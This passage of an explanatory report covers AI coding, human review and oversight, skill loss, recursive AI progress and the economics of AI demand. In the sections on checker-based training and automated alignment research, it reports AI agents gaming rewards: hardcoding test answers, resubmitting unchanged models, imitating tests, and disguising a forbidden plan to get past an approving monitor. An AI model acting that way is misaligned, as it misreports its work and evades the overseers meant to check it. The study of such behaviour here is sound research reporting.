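| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| Very busy accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The last row covers 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes merged in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them fleet operators and believe the owners use automation, but chose the accounts by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote the changes. The accounts' share of merged changes rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to 15 percent in spring 2026.

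People still review most ordinary changes, but they write less than half as many comments per line. Much of that drop comes from changes getting larger. Where the researchers detected no AI use, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell only from about 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewers probably look less closely at each line than before, unless the extra lines are routine. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which few people would read anyway.

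The differences in review rates are less certain. When Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with many regular contributors than to those with many changes, the gap between AI-assisted and other changes disappeared, and people reviewed 78 percent of each in June 2026. The drop for very busy accounts also depends on which projects the comparison includes. In projects that were active throughout the study, people reviewed 44 percent of those accounts' changes in June 2026, only slightly less than in early 2024. The 20 percent figure therefore seems to come largely from newer or less active projects.

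Public projects may also differ from the laboratories that build the leading models, where a few employees have said they have mostly stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, thought people were still reading it one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues chose these remarks to support a proposal, and it is unclear how many of the employees' colleagues would say the same.

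### Why a person's approval may mean little

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained this problem with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a plant because a computer controls it better than a person can, and then ask a person to check that the computer is working properly. The operator's skills fade because they get little practice, but they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

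Watching the plant doesn't keep the operator ready to take over. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Operators also needed time to get a feel for the plant. Those who ran one by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what it was doing, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

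Bainbridge's account fits some AI systems better than others. A security analyst who takes over during an attack is in much the same position as the plant operator. The account fits code reviewers less well, because they can usually spend an hour on a change if they need to, and they have too much to look at rather than too little. For failures that happen too fast for people, Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Where stopping is not an option, she said the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she concluded that the plant should not be built.

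A person with plenty of time can still fall into *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its work too little. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, distinguishes between accepting a wrong suggestion, such as a routine that duplicates an existing one, and failing to notice something the system left out, such as a missing test. He also points out that programmers who write code by hand have to understand it for it to work. A reviewer, however, can approve a change that they only think they understand.

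Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The European Union's AI Act expects the people who oversee high-risk systems to remain alert to automation bias, but Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether anyone can realistically do this. Their position paper draws on other people's research. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers commented slightly more on AI-authored changes than on comparable ones, so automation bias is not inevitable.

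### What people learn when AI writes the code

Bainbridge worried that the first people to supervise an automated plant relied on skills they had learned by running it by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. The same may be true of today's senior programmers, who learned to write code without AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI affects learning among 52 regular Python programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio. A random half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution, while the others had only web search and the instructions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

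The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about three-quarters of a standard deviation) and was not significantly faster. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill most needed to supervise AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them alone.

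Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it scored 39 percent on average. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65 percent, and two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it about that code scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious participants may simply have learned more.

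That experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant instead of an agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and built more accurate games, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone had to extend their game without the agent, the two groups did about equally well, apparently because the agent users' better starting code made up for their weaker understanding. The agent users knew they understood less and still preferred the agent.

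*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller effect when 35 students, academics and developers looked for planted faults. On average, participants found 11 percent more faults in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with a language model, and worked 20 percent faster. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, but debugged about as much as before.

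Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that people understand code less well when AI writes it for them. None of them lasted long enough to test whether a programmer's general skill declines over years of working this way.

### The case that people are moving up

People often lose tasks, and some of the detailed knowledge behind them, without losing control. Shen and Tamkin mention factory workers who went from manual labour to supervising robots, and accountants who stopped doing calculations and spent more time on tax strategy. In both cases people remained responsible for the result and liable for mistakes. Few programmers today can read the machine instructions a compiler produces from their code, but hardly anyone thinks this has put software beyond human control.

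On this view, people are moving into roles where they set goals, handle exceptions and take legal responsibility. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run while "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". Bainbridge also expected people to keep a substantial role in automated systems, because some automation would cost more than it was worth and because the public would not accept risky systems without people in them.

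The argument is convincing about goals, since whoever decides what the bank's payment software should do has more control than whoever types the code. But a compiler follows fixed rules that engineers have tested thoroughly, whereas an agent given a vague request has to guess what the person wants. Someone who sets goals for agents therefore needs a way to check whether the agents guessed right.

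Having a person handle exceptions is a weaker safeguard if the agent decides what counts as an exception, because the person then sees only the problems the agent has detected. Bainbridge also observed that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. A programmer who sees only the strangest failures gets little practice with ordinary code, and most programmers learn what a failure looks like through that practice.

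Legal responsibility alone gives a person no control. Bodkin and colleagues cite Elish (2019), who uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. But responsibility can motivate people to check. Bodkin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

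### Telling a new role from exclusion

An approval button is poor evidence that a person is still in charge. If a reviewer approves 98 of every 100 changes, the changes may be good, or she may have stopped reading them. Her manager could test this by giving her ten changes with known faults and making sure that none of them goes live. Her approval means much more if she catches eight of them than if she catches one.

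Whether people can stop using AI agents needs to be tested separately. A company could switch its agents off for a week and see whether staff do the work more slowly or can't do it at all. A hospital or bank might have to try this in one department first.

Records of what people changed can show how much authority they have. Staff who sometimes reject an agent's plan, and whose agents then do something else, have much more say than staff who only choose when the agents start. Such records would also help detect gradual disempowerment, since they could show human decisions making less difference over the years. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some figures on how often staff intervene in their agents' work, but as Bodkin and colleagues note, a person can intervene because a program crashed, without understanding its code.

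The test that will take longest is whether programmers who have always worked with agents can diagnose a serious fault as well as their older colleagues can. If they can, the profession has probably moved to higher-level work, but if they can't, companies are relying on older programmers' skills without developing them in newer ones.

### Making staff explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for the leading AI laboratories. The people responsible for a piece of AI research or software would have to explain it to independent experts.

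The auditors choose a piece of work, which might consist of hundreds of code changes, and study it before telling the team. They call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes, and the auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Each important part must have someone on the team who can explain it, but no one has to know everything. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

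If the team fails, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has repaired the gap. If the team fails repeatedly, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything. Individuals face no punishment, because punishment would give them a strong reason to bluff.

In one of the paper's invented examples, a team has built a system that ranks trained models and passes the best one to other teams. The leader explains the design well and says the system excludes any training run that ended early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, the team finds that the code instead fills in the missing results with average ones, so an incomplete run could rank first. Nobody knows whether one already has. The team fails the audit, even though its routine records had looked healthy and a person had reviewed every change.

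Auditors could check only a sample. If a share *f* of a laboratory's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The method is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but it could easily miss one dangerous component unless auditors also choose work that looks risky.

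Nobody has piloted these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff's time, not counting the time needed to give auditors access to internal systems. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, a small expense for a leading laboratory. Qualified auditors may be harder to find, and auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may hesitate to fail it. If every team in the pilot passed, that could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were too easy.

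The larger burden is the time staff would need to keep up their understanding. The typical regular contributor in Bodkin and colleagues' data submitted about 6,300 lines of code per quarter in early 2024 and 17,700 in spring 2026. If careful reading takes an hour per 200 lines, reading their own code would have taken 31 hours in the earlier quarter and 89 in the later one, out of perhaps 500 working hours. That is still manageable, but at five times the current volume, reading would fill nearly the whole quarter. Strict audits would therefore throttle releases, because a laboratory could release only as much as its staff could explain. A laboratory that accepted this limit alone might fall behind its rivals, and Bodkin and colleagues would like governments to eventually make the audits compulsory.

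## Does answering AI with AI make AI more capable?

If staff already struggle to understand what their agents produce, more capable agents would leave them further behind. Answering AI with AI could make AI more capable in three ways. Developers can train a model on scores from the systems that check its output, have AI do part of the research behind the next model, and treat attackers' use of AI as a reason to build stronger models for defenders.

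### Training on a checker's score

A test suite, a detector or an AI reviewer gives a verdict on each piece of work, and developers can use that verdict to train the model that did the work. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*. With a test suite, it goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several programs, say eight, for the same problem.
2. The test suite runs each program and scores it 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
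3. The training software compares each score with the average. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so those two are 0.75 above it and the other six are 0.25 below.
4. It adjusts the model so that programs like the two that passed become more likely, and programs like the others less likely.
5. It repeats this for thousands of other problems.

Automatic checkers are very useful for training because nobody has to show the model a correct program. But if all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need harder problems as the model improves.

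In training, the reward depends only on a program's score, not on how the program earned it. Suppose 2 of every 100 programs really solve the problem, and another 6 pass only because they contain the right answers for the test inputs. Three-quarters of the rewarded programs are then shortcuts, and training makes shortcuts more common. If better tests reject five of those six, two-thirds of the rewarded programs are real solutions.

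The value of this training depends heavily on how hard the checker is to fool. Lean's kernel is an excellent checker, provided that someone else writes the theorems. AI reviewers of scientific papers are worse, since authors have raised their papers' scores by rewriting them without adding evidence. In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) trained a text generator on a detector's score. The generator learned to get past that detector, but this carried over only partly to other detectors, and its writing became simpler.

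### AI agents that correct other models

AI agents can also use a checker's score to search for better ways to train a model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research programme, tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, received the scores on three to five public safety tests, and then started again.

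To guard against shortcuts, Chen and Wen's team combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which favours methods that help on every test. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap to a perfect score on one test and 10 percent on another gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while one that closes half of each gap gets 0.5. The team also kept one test hidden from the agents.

The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour on the hidden tests and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to optimise for, the improvement did not carry over. This fits the concern about checkers and suggests that several different checkers together are much harder to satisfy with a trick.

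For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after about six hours on average. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

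A monitor found 39 cases of cheating among the 1,601 methods that agents proposed. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI system that had to approve it. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

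In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the same ten behaviours. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. A weaker model can evidently help train a stronger one. However, the training made the stronger model better behaved rather than more capable, and people had chosen the problems and how to measure them.

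Results like these may not hold outside the experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an earlier project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. AI agents closed 97 percent with 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing, but their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

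### How much of its research Anthropic leaves to Claude

Anthropic has published several measures of how much Claude contributes to its work. The last row below comes from a September announcement that Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The other rows come from *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
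| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8 (spring 2026) |
| Speed-up Claude achieves on a small training program | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
| Claude's next step judged better than a researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

"Leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

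Anthropic itself calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, a job that took 100 hours still takes about 56, because the other 50 hours of work remain. Kwa (2026), of the research nonprofit METR, calculated that eight times as much code implies that researchers' output has more than doubled, assuming each line is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

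The comparison of next steps also favors Claude, because Anthropic chose moments when a researcher had gone off course. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, a judge preferred Claude's suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. In both cases, the judge was another Claude model.

In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show rapid progress, because it was preparing to go public when it released the June figures, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

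All this AI work creates a need for more oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic's systems also flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which went to people. If reading a transcript takes ten minutes, reading all the flagged ones would take just over 400 full-time staff. That would be expensive but possible for a company valued at almost $1 trillion, but it would not be possible for people to approve each of more than a billion actions in a month.

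### Can the process sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without starting a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when there would be a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stop growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Three quantities matter:

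- The return to research is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they put this at 1.
- The gain in research effort from a model that is one index point better is the least certain of the three. Call it *x*.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5, which means that making algorithms 10 percent more efficient adds about 0.65 points.

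Progress sustains itself if

1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1,

which requires *x* to be at least about 0.15. In other words, a model that is one point better has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Algorithms then become about 15 percent more efficient, which adds roughly another point, and the process can continue.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over 16 index points, the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives 9 percent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made researchers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself.

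The 9 percent is probably too high as an average, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and research also depends on computing, which AI assistance doesn't supply. But the effect may have increased recently, which an average wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

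Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9 percent, each point of progress sets off a little under 0.6 of another point. This fraction works much like the loop gain *g*. If the numbers stayed constant and staff and computing kept growing at their usual rates, progress would in the long run be 1/(1 − *g*) times as fast as without the feedback, or a little over twice as fast. If staff and computing stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down.

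Even feedback above the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half of the computing. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Further work on that process can never bring the total below 50, so progress stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other. Shortages of data or of computing for experiments could also stall progress. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research computing on experiments rather than final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

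They also think AI progress is more likely to speed up in a narrow range of tasks than in everything at once. Work in software and mathematics is easy to check automatically, so models can improve quickly at it, including at the parts of AI research that involve only making code run faster. A model could become far better at these tasks without becoming much more useful to a hospital or a law firm.

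### Has progress become faster?

In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR came closer to finding one in November. After 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, it concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

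From Anthropic's own benchmark index, METR calculated that Anthropic's model development since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and thought that growth in computing did not explain it. Most of that effect came from AI helping researchers, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

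If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the increase, which is 40 percent of the current pace, or between 18 and 53 percent across METR's overall range. So AI's help with research may explain a large part of Anthropic's progress, but probably less than everything else combined.

This estimate is better than a staff survey, but outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. The benchmark index may also overstate the improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check. In addition, progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison.

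A doubled pace is consistent with the calculation by Cunningham, who also works at METR. AI could be doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress by helping its staff, and that progress could still slow down if the company stopped adding people and chips.

Computing has been growing very quickly for much longer. The amount used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while one widely used estimate is that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. On those figures, computing accounts for a little under 60 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. People did most of the algorithmic work, since the estimate predates coding agents. Other estimates put algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, which would make computing the smaller part.

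A sudden improvement in a new model may also come from using more computing power to train it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd suggested this as a possible reason for one jump in agents' test results, but doubted that such an increase could continue. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

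### Defence as a reason to build stronger models

Companies may also build more capable AI because they think defenders need it. The most prominent example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in the first weeks. That is about a fifth of the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2025, although the two counts may use different standards.

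Early access gives defenders a head start, which is a fairly strong reason to share an existing model but a much weaker reason to build the next one. Anthropic says the bottleneck has already moved from finding flaws to patching them, so a model that finds more flaws would be of limited use to defenders unless it also helped patch them. A company could also repeat the argument for every new model, because each one eventually gives attackers capabilities that defenders then have to match.

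Anthropic says it would welcome a slowdown if other leading developers verifiably slowed down too, but warns that a company that stopped alone would mostly change who was in front. This competition gives each company a reason to keep developing AI whether or not anyone is attacking computer networks.

Defence has probably not added much to the pace of AI progress so far. Mythos Preview is a general model, and Anthropic's staff also used it to write code and run experiments. Customers pay for those abilities, so Anthropic would very likely have built a similar model even if no attacker had used AI.

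## Can demand for AI grow apart from what people want?

Demand for AI is what economists call *derived demand*, which means that customers buy a thing only because it helps produce something else that somebody wants. Builders buy bricks because people want houses, and if people stop buying houses, brick sales fall. An economist could say the same about AI review, detection and defence. A firm buys AI review to get working software and AI defence to get a safe network, so the purchase still depends on what a person wants, however many machines do the work in between.

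Derived demand limits how much a firm will spend on a self-feeding loop. Suppose a new feature is worth $100 to a software firm, and the first round of AI work on it costs $10. If each dollar of AI work sets off another 50 cents' worth (a loop gain of 0.5), the whole chain costs $20 and the firm comes out $80 ahead. At a gain of 0.9, the chain costs $100 and the firm breaks even. At a higher gain, a firm that watched its costs would cut the chain short or drop the feature.

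However, this limit depends on what the feature is worth to the firm paying for it, which may differ from what it is worth to everyone else. A sale taken from a rival brings in as much money as a sale to a new customer. A firm can also pay for something it wrongly expects people to want.

### When both sides buy AI

Economists use *contests* to study situations in which each side spends money to improve its chance of winning a prize, and the loser doesn't get its money back. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* describes the standard version, which Gordon Tullock introduced.

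Suppose two companies compete for a contract that would bring the winner a profit of *V*. They put effort *G*₁ and *G*₂ into their proposals, and each unit of effort costs *c*. In the simplest version, a company's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so the first company can expect to make

*V* × *G*₁/(*G*₁ + *G*₂) − *cG*₁.

It keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the expected winnings, which happens when

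*V* × *G*₂/(*G*₁ + *G*₂)² = *c*.

Two identical companies choose the same effort *G*. The left side is then *V*/(4*G*), so *G* = *V*/(4*c*), and each company spends *cG* = *V*/4, which does not depend on the cost of effort *c*.

If the contract is worth $1,000 and a unit of effort costs $1, each company puts in 250 units and spends $250. If AI halves the cost, each puts in 500 units, still spends $250, and still has an even chance of winning. The companies do twice as much work for the same result. If they used to pay people to write the proposals and now pay AI suppliers, the AI industry gains $500 in sales.

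Neither company can easily refuse to take part. Suppose the AI tool that halves the cost of effort also has a fixed price of $100. The table gives your expected profit, which I calculated from Tullock's formula with each company choosing its best effort:

| | Rival doesn't buy the tool | Rival buys the tool |
|---|---|---|
| You don't buy the tool | $250 | $111 |
| You buy the tool | $344 | $150 |

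As with two opponents deciding whether to pause, each of you does better by buying the tool whatever the other does, so you both buy it and make $150 each instead of $250. This is ordinary derived demand, because each of you wants the contract, but you would both be better off if nobody sold the tool.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the market for research assistants who hope to start a doctorate. In its model, each person gains by adopting AI, but competition erodes the benefit, and people have to put in more effort just to keep their relative standing. This result comes from theory, not from data on research assistants.

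Waste grows with the number of contestants. Corchón's formula implies that *n* identical contestants together spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, so two spend half and ten spend 90 percent. AI may therefore do more harm by making contests easy to enter, as it has with job applications, than by helping existing contestants.

The result that spending stays the same depends on each unit of effort costing as much as the last. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) includes a case in which each unit costs a contestant more than the last. In that case, halving the cost parameter doubles total spending, so cheaper AI would raise the total spent on the contest.

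Spending on contests can also fall. If effort affects the odds only half as strongly (an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1 in Tullock's formula), each of two contestants competing for a prize worth *V* spends *V*/8 instead of *V*/4. Something like this may happen in hiring. On Freelancer.com, employers gave less weight to well-tailored proposals once AI could write them, so applicants have less reason to pay for better ones.

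Some contests also produce something useful. Corchón argues that a planner concerned with social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might subsidise research and development. Two software firms that compete to fix more bugs may keep the same market shares, but their customers get better software. The gloomy result fits job applications and sales proposals better, because most of the effort goes into being chosen.

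Even a wasteful contest still depends on what people want, because spending rises and falls with the prize. In the basic model, halving the prize halves the spending. Business schools set the prize when they reward publication in a short list of journals, and they could lower it.

### Paying for the same security

Attackers and defenders are in a contest too, but the defender only wants to keep what it already has. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker whose AI makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's AI less effective. The chance of a successful break-in is

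*q* = *q*₀*h*/[*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *D*)],

where *q*₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, *h* is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, and *D* is the protection that the defender gets from its own AI.

In an invented example, a company has a 20 percent chance of a break-in. It buys AI defence that gives a *D* of 1, and the chance falls to 11 percent. The attacker then adopts AI that doubles the strength of the attack and halves the effect of the defence, and the chance rises to 25 percent. If the company doubles its spending on AI defence, the chance returns to 20 percent. Without any AI defence, it would now be 33 percent, so the company can be right to buy every piece of protection and still end up no safer than when it started.

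Bono shows that, under certain conditions, the two sides settle at a stable level of investment wherever they start, so spending need not keep rising. One condition is that the attacker's AI doesn't wear down the defence too quickly. If it does, there may be more than one possible outcome.

A company's protection can also push attacks onto others. An attacker looking for valuable, poorly protected targets may respond to one company's better defences by attacking another. Bono therefore argues that companies spend too much on their own defences and too little on sharing information about attacks. In his model, he proves that attackers gain nothing from having more systems to choose from if a single defender runs them all and evidence of an attack on one is fully useful for protecting the rest. His claim that many separate companies overspend is plausible, but he argues for it only informally.

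### Software that hardly anyone uses

Demand for AI can also grow without serving what people want when developers use it to make software that nobody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI now may be using it privately.

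The effect of AI shrinks steadily between the writing of code and the release of a finished product. With all three kinds of tool, the estimated increases are:

| Measure | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

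On these averages, each release now involves about 13 times as many changed lines as before. Some of that increase is probably due to agents' tendency to write wordy code, but that can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, which can't publish a release directly.

Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck in the later stages, such as reviewing and launching software. They fitted a simple model to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If the output of one stage becomes *x* times as large and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of that next stage becomes

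(0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as large. With autocomplete, developers changed 3.28 times as many lines. The formula turns this into a 54 percent increase in files and, after four more stages, a 9 percent increase in releases. The measured increases were 51 and 10 percent.

In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only a little over 9 percent, because the terms containing *x* would vanish and human effort would set the limit. Agents have raised releases by more than that, since they also help with later stages such as opening pull requests. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the process.

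Newly released software still needs users. Demirer and colleagues looked at new products in several online stores, including Apple's App Store, which added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024 and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. The number of new Android apps had been falling for years and recovered modestly.

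Use of the new products did not rise to match. New Apple apps received about as many total ratings in their first three months in 2025 as in 2024, and new Android apps received about as many total downloads. Downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, continuing an earlier decline. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

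Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought consumers no important benefit, not even a better match for some people's tastes. That conclusion is slightly too strong. If the share of extensions that reach ten downloads falls from 82 to 69 percent, the number that reach it still rises as long as the total number of extensions grows by more than about a fifth, and that total more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. More people may have found an extension that suited them, even though total downloads fell.

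Ratings are also only a rough guide to how much people use an app, and the newest apps have had little time to find an audience. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves. Books may differ from apps. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon. Average quality fell, but readers still gained from the wider choice.

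A developer can reasonably make an app that will probably fail. Suppose a successful app earns $10,000. If it costs $5,000 to make, the developer needs at least a 50 percent chance of success to break even. If AI reduces the cost to $100, a 1 percent chance is enough, and 99 of every 100 such apps might find no users. The demand for AI would still derive from what developers hope people will want, but most of those hopes would be wrong.

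Unused apps don't create a self-feeding loop by themselves. They may create some work for the store that checks them, but they bring few complaints or feature requests. Users also have limited time, so developers may be in another contest for the same attention. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports Demirer's advice to move staff and other resources to the later stages. That would help more software get finished, but it wouldn't give people more time to use it.

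### Machines that make more machines

In an ordinary economy, companies that make too many unwanted apps eventually run out of money. But an economy could in principle keep growing with hardly any consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann (1971), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, a reprint of a paper from the 1930s, described an economy in which goods are made mainly from other goods. He assumed that:

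- Production can be circular, with one good used to make a second and the second used to make the first.
- Doubling all the inputs to a process doubles its output.
- Land, raw materials and labour never run short.
- Workers consume only what they need to live, and owners reinvest everything else.

In a simple example, each unit of power equipment makes two units of chips in a year, each unit of chips makes 1.125 units of power equipment, and everything wears out in use. An economy that starts with 400 units of chips and 300 of power equipment has 600 and 450 a year later, then 900 and 675 the year after. It grows by 50 percent a year even though nobody consumes anything.

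If people take a tenth of the output each year for their own use, growth falls to 35 percent, and if they take a third, it stops. So human consumption slows growth in this economy, whereas a business normally needs customers in order to grow.

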